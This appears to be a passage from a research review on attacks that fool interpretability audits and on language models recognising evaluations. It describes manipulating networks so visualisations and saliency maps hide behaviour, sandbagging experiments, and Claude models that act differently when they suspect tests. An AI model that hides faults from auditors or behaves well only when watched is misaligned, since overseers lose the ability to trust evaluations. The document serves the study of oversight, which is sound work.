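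The proof that the procedure reaches the target assumes that there are no random shifts or rotations. The attack still worked on ResNet-50 when these were used, but less precisely. Bareeva and colleagues made the wolf spider unit produce a picture with the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian and the green of its tennis ball, but not the target photograph's composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs with an AUROC of 1.00. Small networks lost far more accuracy. Among 16 networks trained on tiny images, the drop was 51 percentage points for the smallest and about 2 for the largest.

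They also staged an audit of a weapon detector. They had trained it on data that labelled every assault rifle as harmless, so it let all of them through. An auditor could discover this by visualising the pattern of activations that corresponds to assault rifles and noticing that it makes the detector more likely to answer "no weapon". After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still let every assault rifle through, and it recognised 98.0 per cent of other weapons, compared with 99.3 per cent before.

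### The same split in ordinary networks

Most networks have no deliberately misleading circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the last as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they ranked the activations that two images produced and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualisation from the same class. They put the averages on a common scale:

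similarity = (r_vis − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if r_same = 0.50, r_different = 0.20 and r_vis = 0.23, the score is 0.1.

In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the score was close to 0. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Unfamiliar content does not seem to explain the low scores, because photographs of objects from outside the 1,000 classes resembled other photographs of the same kind of object much more closely than the visualisations resembled photographs.

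Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process photographs. The result is strong evidence against trusting the visualisations without further checks, but it comes from ten classes, one network and one visualisation method. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a visualisation that filled the frame with correct cat features could score low partly because of its layout.

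A high score would not prove that a visualisation is reliable either. If all the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, the visualisation of a unit that responds only to grass might also show cows. That picture could pass the test and still mislead the auditor about what the unit detects.

### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method of this type. They assume that a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1 and that the visualisation is perfect, meaning the auditor knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The auditor must then predict the activation for some other image.

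Guessing the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule for predicting activations from visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, even if the auditor knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

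A one-pixel image shows why. Suppose its brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and two units both have activation 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Their visualisations can be identical, but at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so the auditor can't tell from the visualisations whether a unit's activation there is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

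Even strong assumptions about a function do little to restore the guarantee. Assuming that it never decreases is not enough, because neither unit in the example ever decreases. The guarantee holds for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, and a weaker version holds for functions known to change very slowly.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that mislead in this way. They cite an experiment in which people using visualisations did better than chance at judging which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. However, the two photographs were extreme cases, and people did better still when real photographs replaced the visualisations. The theorem also covers only what an auditor can infer from the visualisation. An auditor with the weights can run the network on any photograph and measure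 the activation.

### Why gradients can change while answers stay the same

Saliency maps don't use synthetic images. Each one shows the gradient of a network's answer to a real photograph, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient therefore describes how the network would answer slightly altered images, and most of those alterations never occur in real photographs, so the method is less safe than its use of real input suggests.

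Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained the consequences geometrically. A simple case has two dimensions. Suppose a lender records income and tax, and everyone pays 40 per cent of their income in tax. On a graph, all the applicants lie on the line tax = 0.4 × income. Consider the score

income + λ · (tax − 0.4 × income).

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so λ doesn't affect their scores, but it does change the gradient, which is (1 − 0.4λ, λ). With λ = 0, the gradient is (1, 0) and the model appears to use only income. With λ = 2.5, it is (0, 2.5) and the model appears to use only tax. Tests on real applicants can't distinguish the two models, because their scores differ only for inputs off the line.

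Anders and colleagues used the same trick to hide discrimination. In their example, a lender's score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) changes the gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look negligible. An auditor could still expose this version by adding the contributions of income and tax. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a tax of 0.4, income contributes 400.1 and tax contributes −400, for a total of 0.1, while gender contributes 0.9 or −0.9.

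Photographs leave far more room to change a network's explanations without changing its answers. Anders and colleagues assumed that real images vary in only d independent ways, where d is much smaller than the number of pixels, D. They proved that for any network and any saliency map an attacker might want, another network exists that gives the same answers on all real images and produces nearly that map. If the map's values are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most d/D. For images with 784 pixels that varied in 20 ways, it would be at most 0.026.

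The proof shows only that such networks exist, so the researchers also trained some. These networks classified small images of digits, clothes and other objects, and their saliency maps showed the number 42 whatever the image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

An auditor can also use this geometry to defend against manipulation, by keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the two-dimensional example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2.5) both become (0.86, 0.34), so the two models get the same explanation. The projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attacker trained against them. However, the auditor has to work out the directions in which real data vary, which took 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small colour images.

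### Larger networks and tables

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already altered the saliency maps of three large image networks. They retrained each network to classify photographs correctly while producing a misleading map. One version aimed to make the map highlight the edges of every photograph. With Grad-CAM, a popular method that calculates gradients at a late layer, this succeeded for 82 to 97 per cent of validation photographs, depending on the network. In most versions of the attack, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points or less.

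A more ambitious version swapped the explanations for two objects in the same image, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine. When Heo and colleagues targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, the swap worked on more than 94 per cent of test images for one network but almost never for another. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of a photograph, was also much harder to fool. Producing a convincing false map for it reduced the network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even when a correct answer anywhere in the top five predictions counted.

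Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to tabular data in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They retrained neural networks with a penalty on the gradient for a sensitive feature, such as gender. The networks did not need to detect explainer queries. Before retraining, on census data used to predict income, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people, and a gradient-based version of SHAP did so for about 3,800. After retraining, those counts fell to averages of 29 and less than one over ten runs.

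A network can still use gender even if its gradient with respect to gender is small. Gender usually has only two values in such data, and the network's output can be flat near each value but change sharply between them. In a workshop version of the paper, Dimanov and colleagues report that the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which they take as evidence that the feature still mattered.

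This evidence for hidden discrimination is weaker than the evidence for altered explanations. Some of the six explanation methods that Dimanov and colleagues tested should have detected a large jump between the two values, because several of them compare records that are far apart. Some of the networks may actually have come to depend less on gender itself. After retraining, unfairness rose by some measures and fell by others. Dimanov and colleagues stress that a model can treat groups very unequally without using the sensitive feature at all, so a low importance score doesn't prove that a model is fair, even if the score is accurate.

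### Checks on real inputs

An auditor who has the weights can compare a network's internal activity on real and artificial inputs. In the added circuit, unit B is inactive for almost every photograph and unit C is inactive for almost every visualisation. An auditor who recorded both would find a sharp division that has no obvious use in classifying photographs. A low similarity score alone would not reveal manipulation, because the ordinary Inception-V1 also scored close to 0 in most layers. The auditor would need to compare the score with those of unmanipulated networks of the same design.

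Bareeva and colleagues recommend finding the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly. After their attack on the weapon detector, the top 100 photographs for the assault-rifle pattern included no penguins and were mostly the same as before. An auditor who saw a penguin in the visualisation but rifles in the photographs would know that something was wrong. This check works only if the auditor's collection of photographs includes the objects the attacker wants to hide.

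*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both a unit's visualisation and the photographs that activate it most. Bareeva and colleagues object that this attack preserves the network's accuracy without explicitly preserving its internal activity, so it may also change what the unit does. If so, the new photographs could fairly represent what the altered unit does.

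An auditor can test a saliency map by altering the pixels it marks as important and seeing whether the network's answer changes. Heo and colleagues did this to check that one of their retrained networks still relied on the same parts of the photographs as the original. Altering the pixels that the original map highlighted affected both networks almost equally. Altering the pixels that the false map highlighted had less effect than altering pixels at random. An auditor could discover this second result without seeing the original network. But the altered photographs are artificial, so a network with a detector like E could answer them differently too.

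Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and to combine it with real images. The same caution applies to probes and steering in language models when researchers derive them from prompts they wrote themselves, because a direction that separates those prompts may represent something different in real conversations.

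## Measuring whether language models can tell a test from real use

Nobody builds a test detector into a language model, so researchers have to measure whether the model can recognise a test. One way is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of this kind. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and questioned nine leading models of the time. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

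People did better, scoring about 0.92 according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). They scored 0.819 on chat transcripts alone, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Signs of a test included testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test makes the task easier than it would be in a real test. The model sees the whole transcript and has been told to look for signs of a test, whereas in a real test it sees only the conversation so far and has to suspect a test unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. That interpretation assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

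### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues, who work at LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, updated the 2025 method. Of their 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests and 333 from real use. The tests include software repair, hacking exercises, questions about hazardous knowledge and scenarios that pressure a model to lie. Most of the real transcripts are public chats and coding sessions that users have shared.

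Some of the labels are debatable. The real-use half includes 20 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, and one collection of toxic prompts appears in both halves. Calling such a transcript a test may be reasonable.

The benchmark has a pool of 20 questions. Most ask directly about testing or purpose, and three are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions whose answers point to a test:

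P(eval) = (1/K) · Σ vₖ,

where K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. If four answers out of five point to a test, the score is 0.8.

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose questions for each model separately. They took a fifth of the transcripts, tried every set of up to five questions, and kept the set with the highest AUROC. They tried 21,699 sets, so the best set's score partly reflects luck, but the chosen questions also beat randomly chosen ones on transcripts not used to select them. Compared with Needham and colleagues' questions, they raised AUROC by up to 0.08, although three of the six models gained nothing.

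The twelve models given the full test had AUROCs ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each closed-source family. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose by 0.13 from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but Haiku is its line of small models, so the gain may reflect model size as well as age. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

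All twelve models came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest current ones. They also can't show how much models have improved since the 2025 study, because that study used different transcripts.

### Who wrote the transcript

A transcript of real use includes replies from the model the user was talking to, and Li and colleagues found that these replies affect how test-like judges rate the transcript. They had six models each judge real coding sessions from six models. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. These sessions scored an average of 0.155 lower than the others on the scale from 0 to 1.

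The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in the scores, the judge for 27.08 per cent, and particular pairings of writer and judge for 3.21 per cent. Other differences between transcripts accounted for the remaining 58.47 per cent. Every session was real, so the writer's share should have been zero. Because it was so large, a benchmark that takes its real transcripts mostly from Claude will make models look better at recognising tests than one that takes them mostly from Gemini, and the ranking of the models can change too.

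The cause could have been that users bring different tasks to different models. To check, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message, followed by either the original model's reply or one written by the judge. With the original replies, sessions from Opus 4.5 scored 0.57 and those from GPT-5.4 scored 0.72. With the judges' replies, the scores were 0.49 and 0.41. So the tasks given to Opus were slightly more test-like than the others, but its style of reply had hidden this.

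OpenAI researchers had proposed adapting real transcripts for a new model by having it rewrite the last reply. This does not remove the effect, because the original writer accounted for 9.9 per cent of the variance even when the judge rewrote the last nine messages.

The best remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own model family. When there are too few, as for a model that is not yet in use, Li and colleagues adjust the scores of the real transcripts. They group these by the family of the writer and by whether they are chats or agentic tasks, and replace each score s with

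0.9 · s + 0.1 · [μ_own + σ_own · (s − μ_group) / σ_group].

Here μ_group and σ_group are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the transcript's group, and μ_own and σ_own are those for real transcripts from the judge's own family. The bracketed term rescales every group to the same mean and standard deviation. Its weight is only 10 per cent because some groups are small, which makes their averages unreliable.

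The adjustment raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to the result with own-family transcripts for all six models tested. Part of the increase may come from breaking ties. With five questions, a score can take only six values, so many tests and real transcripts have equal scores, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. For example, if a test and a real transcript both score 1 and the bracket for the real one is 0.8, the adjustment lowers the real one's score to 0.98 and leaves the test's at 1. The tie then counts as a full success, although the model has not shown that it can tell them apart any better. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 for the twelve models is unadjusted.

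### Results by benchmark

Li and colleagues also compared how test-like 13 benchmarks looked to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged across the three models, every benchmark scored above 0.83. On two benchmarks, every answer the models gave about every transcript pointed to a test. The lowest average was for Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model improvises a scenario to probe another. Its transcripts scored 0.91 with Opus and 0.97 with Gemini, but 0.62 with GPT-5.4.

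These averages would be more worrying if the same models rarely suspected real use of being a test, because a model that always answered "test" would score 1 on every benchmark without recognising anything. Real sessions scored about 0.5 on average in the experiment with coding sessions, though it used two questions and a partly different set of models.

The wording of the question also matters. For transcripts from a benchmark of real software faults, GPT-5.4 always answered that the motive was to accomplish a practical task when asked about motive, and always answered that the transcript came from a benchmark when asked about its source. Both answers are defensible. In another case, the instructions for building a profit-and-loss spreadsheet mentioned that someone would grade the model's final message. Opus and Gemini took this as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces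 review work too.

### Reading what models write

An auditor can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, rather than asking it directly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and collected three responses to each prompt. GPT-5.4 rated the reasoning from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it believes someone is testing it).

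The share of responses that scored above 0 ranged from 0.17 per cent for Nemotron 49B to 6.1 per cent for Olmo 3 32B. Almost all of these responses scored 1, for weak or ambiguous hints such as a remark that a user might be testing the model's consistency.

Such counts are a lower bound on recognition, especially for models that don't write out their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a rate below 1 per cent for such models. Heidari and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

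A count of stated awareness can still be too high if the grading instructions are loose. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the same responses from 0 to 100 with looser instructions, and about 58 per cent of the smaller Olmo model's responses and 60 per cent of the larger one's scored above 0. They read 80 responses that scored high on this scale but 0 on the strict one. Only four mentioned a test, and most of the others discussed the role that the prompt had assigned to the model, such as a shop manager told not to mention money problems. An auditor comparing rates of stated awareness from two laboratories therefore needs to know that both counted the same things.

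### Probing internal activity

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that it also avoids asking the model about tests, which may itself introduce the idea of one. They used six kinds of probe to examine Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The probe they used came from pairs of short dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair asked the model the same question, such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, but one had the answer "yes" and the other "no". Subtracting the average activations at the "no" answers from those at the "yes" answers gave a direction for each of the model's 80 layers. To classify a new prompt, the probe measures how far the prompt's activations point in that direction.

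On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. Another probe scored slightly higher, at 0.829, but Nguyen and colleagues had built it from the same dataset. They also used these prompts to choose the best layer for every probe, which somewhat inflates all the results.

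They then applied the main probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests, along with 94.2 per cent of those about sandbagging and 80.6 per cent of those involving role play, but only 37 per cent of those presenting short, everyday situations.

Nguyen and colleagues also used steering to check whether the model acts on this information. They gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and told it to do badly. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence that suggested real use to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

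Some features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many separate concepts, recovered up to 25 per cent. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22 per cent, so the improvement may have little to do with recognising tests. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model did not rely on test recognition to sandbag. This is plausible because the model was instructed to do badly and did not need to infer anything from the situation.

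### Tests or test formats

Many tests are multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which few users would write, so a probe may detect the format instead of the purpose. Devbunova separated format from purpose in Llama 3.1 8B. She trained a standard probe to tell exam questions from real user requests. She then tried it on real requests that another model had rewritten in exam format, and on the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark. She also trained a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

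| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | test | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | real use | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in exam format | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format of the requests almost perfectly. Layout mattered more than style, since rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

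Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the difference between tests and real use. That conclusion is less secure, because each kind of prompt came from a single collection and the probe had trained on other prompts from all four. It may instead have learned to recognise dialogues from that particular benchmark. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks of harmful requests as a test, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probe flagged most deception prompts. The prompts may explain the difference, since a harmful request is often one plain sentence and a deception scenario is an elaborate story.

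Nguyen and colleagues did not train their main probe on exam questions, so the criticism applies to it less directly. However, they ruled out only length and special characters as explanations for its success, so other differences in layout could still explain it.

Format also helps models that are asked to classify transcripts. Nayan and colleagues questioned 37 open-weight models about 500 of the 2025 chat transcripts. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. They then used Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, where format no longer reveals the answer. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing.

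A model that recognizes a test only by its format can still mislead an auditor. If it behaves well whenever it sees lettered options, it will pass a multiple-choice test whether or not it has any concept of a test. An auditor can defeat this kind of recognition by changing the layout. If the model infers the purpose of a conversation, the auditor also needs a plausible story, because the model will detect an implausible one.

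### Size and training

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They report that recognition of tests follows a power law in model size, so each doubling in size multiplies it by about the same factor. They suggest using the law to forecast evaluation awareness in future models.

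The evidence for a law is weak. Most of the model families had only one or two sizes, and the largest Gemma 3 model did not fit the trend. The Qwen models did not fit either, but Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them, saying they might have been trained on benchmark data. They also measured recognition as the distance of AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that wrongly ranks real prompts above tests counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

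*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same probing method to more model sizes per family and put the Qwen models back in. Two checks showed no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly about the same 400 prompts. The table gives the probe's AUROC at the best layer and the share of direct questions each model answered correctly.

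| Model | Weights (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Neither measure rises steadily with size. Both fall with size in Gemma 2, and the strongest probe result comes from one of the smallest models. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general power law. But a probe finds only information that lies along one direction, and a larger model may store it differently, so the figures don't show that larger models are worse at recognising tests.

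A model's training seems to affect its ability to tell a test from real use more than its size does. In Nayan and colleagues' comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. Step-by-step reasoning made no reliable difference.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar effect with probes, which need no answer from the model. This suggests that instruction tuning does more than make a model better at answering the question. They used copies of the Olmo 3 models that the developers had released from several stages of training. Probes could already separate tests from real use in the earliest copy, became clearly better after the first round of instruction tuning, and changed little afterwards. Stated awareness also rose after that first round, from 0.5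 to 3.7 per cent of responses in the smaller model.

### Where the three methods disagree

Asking, reading and probing may not measure the same ability. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of their models in pairs, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers less when researchers reframed harmful requests. A model's success when asked about chat transcripts was not significantly correlated with its success when format was controlled (a rank correlation of −0.18) or with the strength of its probe (−0.11).

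Manek's table shows the same disagreement. A probe worked best on Llama 3.2 1B, but that model answered no better than chance when asked, and only 60 per cent of its answers were usable. Manek concludes that models generally represent more than they express. However, the comparison favours the probe. The probe's score comes from the best of many layers and needs no fixed threshold, while a model that answers "test" too often loses accuracy even if it ranks the prompts well.

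Heidari and colleagues examined whether probes that distinguish tests from real use also predict when a model will mention a test in its response. They built the probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. In each of the six models, the probe at the best layer separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well as the probe.

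This result is weaker evidence of a disagreement between the two measures than it appears. All the prompts in this comparison came from MASK, so there were no examples of real use for either measure to distinguish from tests. Fewer than 7 per cent of the responses mentioned a test, so there was little variation for a probe to predict.

Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the probe's direction. Pushing the activations towards "evaluator" raised the average rating for stated awareness by about 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The results for Qwen3 32B were erratic, and strong steering sometimes caused it to produce no text. Steering the other way made no consistent difference, since the ratings were already close to zero. The effect grew with each stage of training in the smaller Olmo model, but was strongest in the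 earliest version of the larger one.

Steering shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that it normally causes the model to treat a prompt as a possible test. The direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply put the idea of an evaluator into the model's reasoning.

Nayan and colleagues came closer to testing recognition itself. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and asked it to classify transcripts, its AUROC fell by up to 0.123. Steering it in random directions had no such effect. Steering other models at a single layer changed AUROC by at most 0.017.

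A low result from one method is poor evidence that a model can't recognise tests. A model that never mentions tests may still identify them when asked, and even if it fails when asked, a probe of its activations may still distinguish tests from real use.

### Chinese models

In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months. It used a test from Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations threatening their goals or continued operation, as Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. Constantin (2026) gives the awareness scores in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent. Of the Chinese models, only Moonshot's Kimi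 K2.6 came at all close, at 60 per cent, while Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent.

Neo Research attributes the rise to the models becoming more capable in general. They may also have become more willing to mention their suspicions. In Chow's example, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If the scores count such remarks, they are lower bounds on how often models had suspicions, and the older models that scored near zero may still have had some. The four open-weight models in EvalDetectBench were all Chinese, and when asked, they did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They included GLM 5.1, as well as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, whose successors Neo Research tested.

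### What imperfect recognition gives the auditor

A model that sometimes misses a test gives the auditor a chance to see how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model has a fault that it never shows in a test it recognises. Let t be the probability that it recognises a test and q the probability that an unrecognised test shows the fault. Each test then exposes the fault with probability (1 − t)q, and n independent tests expose it at least once with probability

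1 − (1 − (1 − t)q)ⁿ.

The table gives the results for q = 0.1, a fault that appears in one unrecognised test out of ten.

| Share of tests recognised (t) | Chance of exposure in 200 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 149 |
| 0.95 | 63% | 598 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 2,995 |

Even if the model recognises 95 per cent of the tests, 200 tests are more likely than not to expose the fault. Making the tests realistic enough to lower the share it recognises, t, from 0.95 to 0.80 helps about as much as running four times as many tests.

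The published AUROCs don't give t, because a model can catch more tests by also flagging more real conversations. As a rough guide, suppose a model scores how likely each conversation is to be a test, and the scores follow one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real use. With an AUROC of 0.89, the best result in EvalDetectBench, a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of tests would also flag 46 per cent of real conversations. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would flag 74 per cent. A model that hid its fault in every conversation it flagged would therefore hide it in much of its real use too, just as the 2020 scaffold discriminated less when its detector mistook real people for queries. But some benchmarks are much easier to recognise than the average, and on those a model could reach a high t with few false alarms.

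The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but auditors often write many variants of one scenario. If the model sees through the scenario, it will probably recognise all the variants. Suppose that the 200 tests are 20 variants each of ten scenarios, and that the model recognises either all the variants of a scenario or none. The chance of exposure is then

1 − [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)²⁰]¹⁰,

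which is 36 per cent for t = 0.95 and q = 0.1, instead of 63 per cent. Further variants hardly help, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the model recognises all ten scenarios. If all 200 tests are variants of one scenario, the chance is only 5 per cent. The expected number of tests that show the fault is one in every case, but with related tests these failures come in clusters, so a few audits see many and most see none.

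A clean result also rules out less when a model doesn't show a fault in the tests it recognises. Suppose the model recognises a share t of tests, and the fault appears in a share q of the cases where it suspects nothing. If 200 independent tests show no fault, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that (1 − t)q is below 1.5 per cent. If the model recognises no tests, q is therefore below 1.5 per cent at the same confidence, but if it recognises 95 per cent of them, q could be almost 30 per cent.

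## Claude models whose conduct changes when they believe they are tested

A model that recognises a test misleads the auditor only if it then behaves differently. Much of the evidence on whether this happens comes from Anthropic's system cards, which report how the company tested each Claude model before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before its release.

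### Stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with an in-house tool that, like Petri, improvises scenarios. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked suspicious or refused to continue for that reason. One simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion, then reversed it as soon as the model disagreed. After the third time, the model replied that people do not change their minds like this and that it thought the user was testing it. As in this case, it often suspected some kind of test without identifying it as a formal safety evaluation.

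Outside testers saw the same tendency. The UK's AI Security Institute found that 16.6 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it was in an evaluation. The earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.5 and 1.6 per cent of the time. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to tests at a rate of 58 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

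Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better than its predecessors. Apollo observed no strategic deception from it, while other models reached rates of up to 12 per cent on some tasks. In about 52,000 runs of Anthropic's own scenarios, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a user for a crime, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice. Apollo found that the model was sometimes more honest in runs where its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested, and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the good result. A crude scenario may also make both the test and the right choice easier to see, which could explain the correlation.

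Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when the institute asked it to classify situations as tests or real use. Training seems to have made it more likely to think of tests, or to mention them, but not much better at identifying them. Anthropic does not fully understand why, but suspects this happened because the company had extended its safety training to situations resembling the tests.

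### Features that grew stronger in training

Anthropic's researchers compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 with a copy saved early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each copy's activity into features, then ranked the features by how much their activity had grown. On several sets of misconduct tests, the ten features that grew most included ones for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. Activity on ordinary documents hardly changed.

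One of these sets consists of honeypots, artificial scenarios that let the model gain by misbehaving. For this set, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

They also exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers replaced each score with

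s_new + α · (s_new − s_old).

If the word "test" scores 2.0 in the new model and 1.5 in the old one, α = 1 raises it to 2.5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier in its responses. It even mentioned them in a scenario where the normal version had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes tended towards the idea of a test without writing it down.

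### Suppressing test recognition

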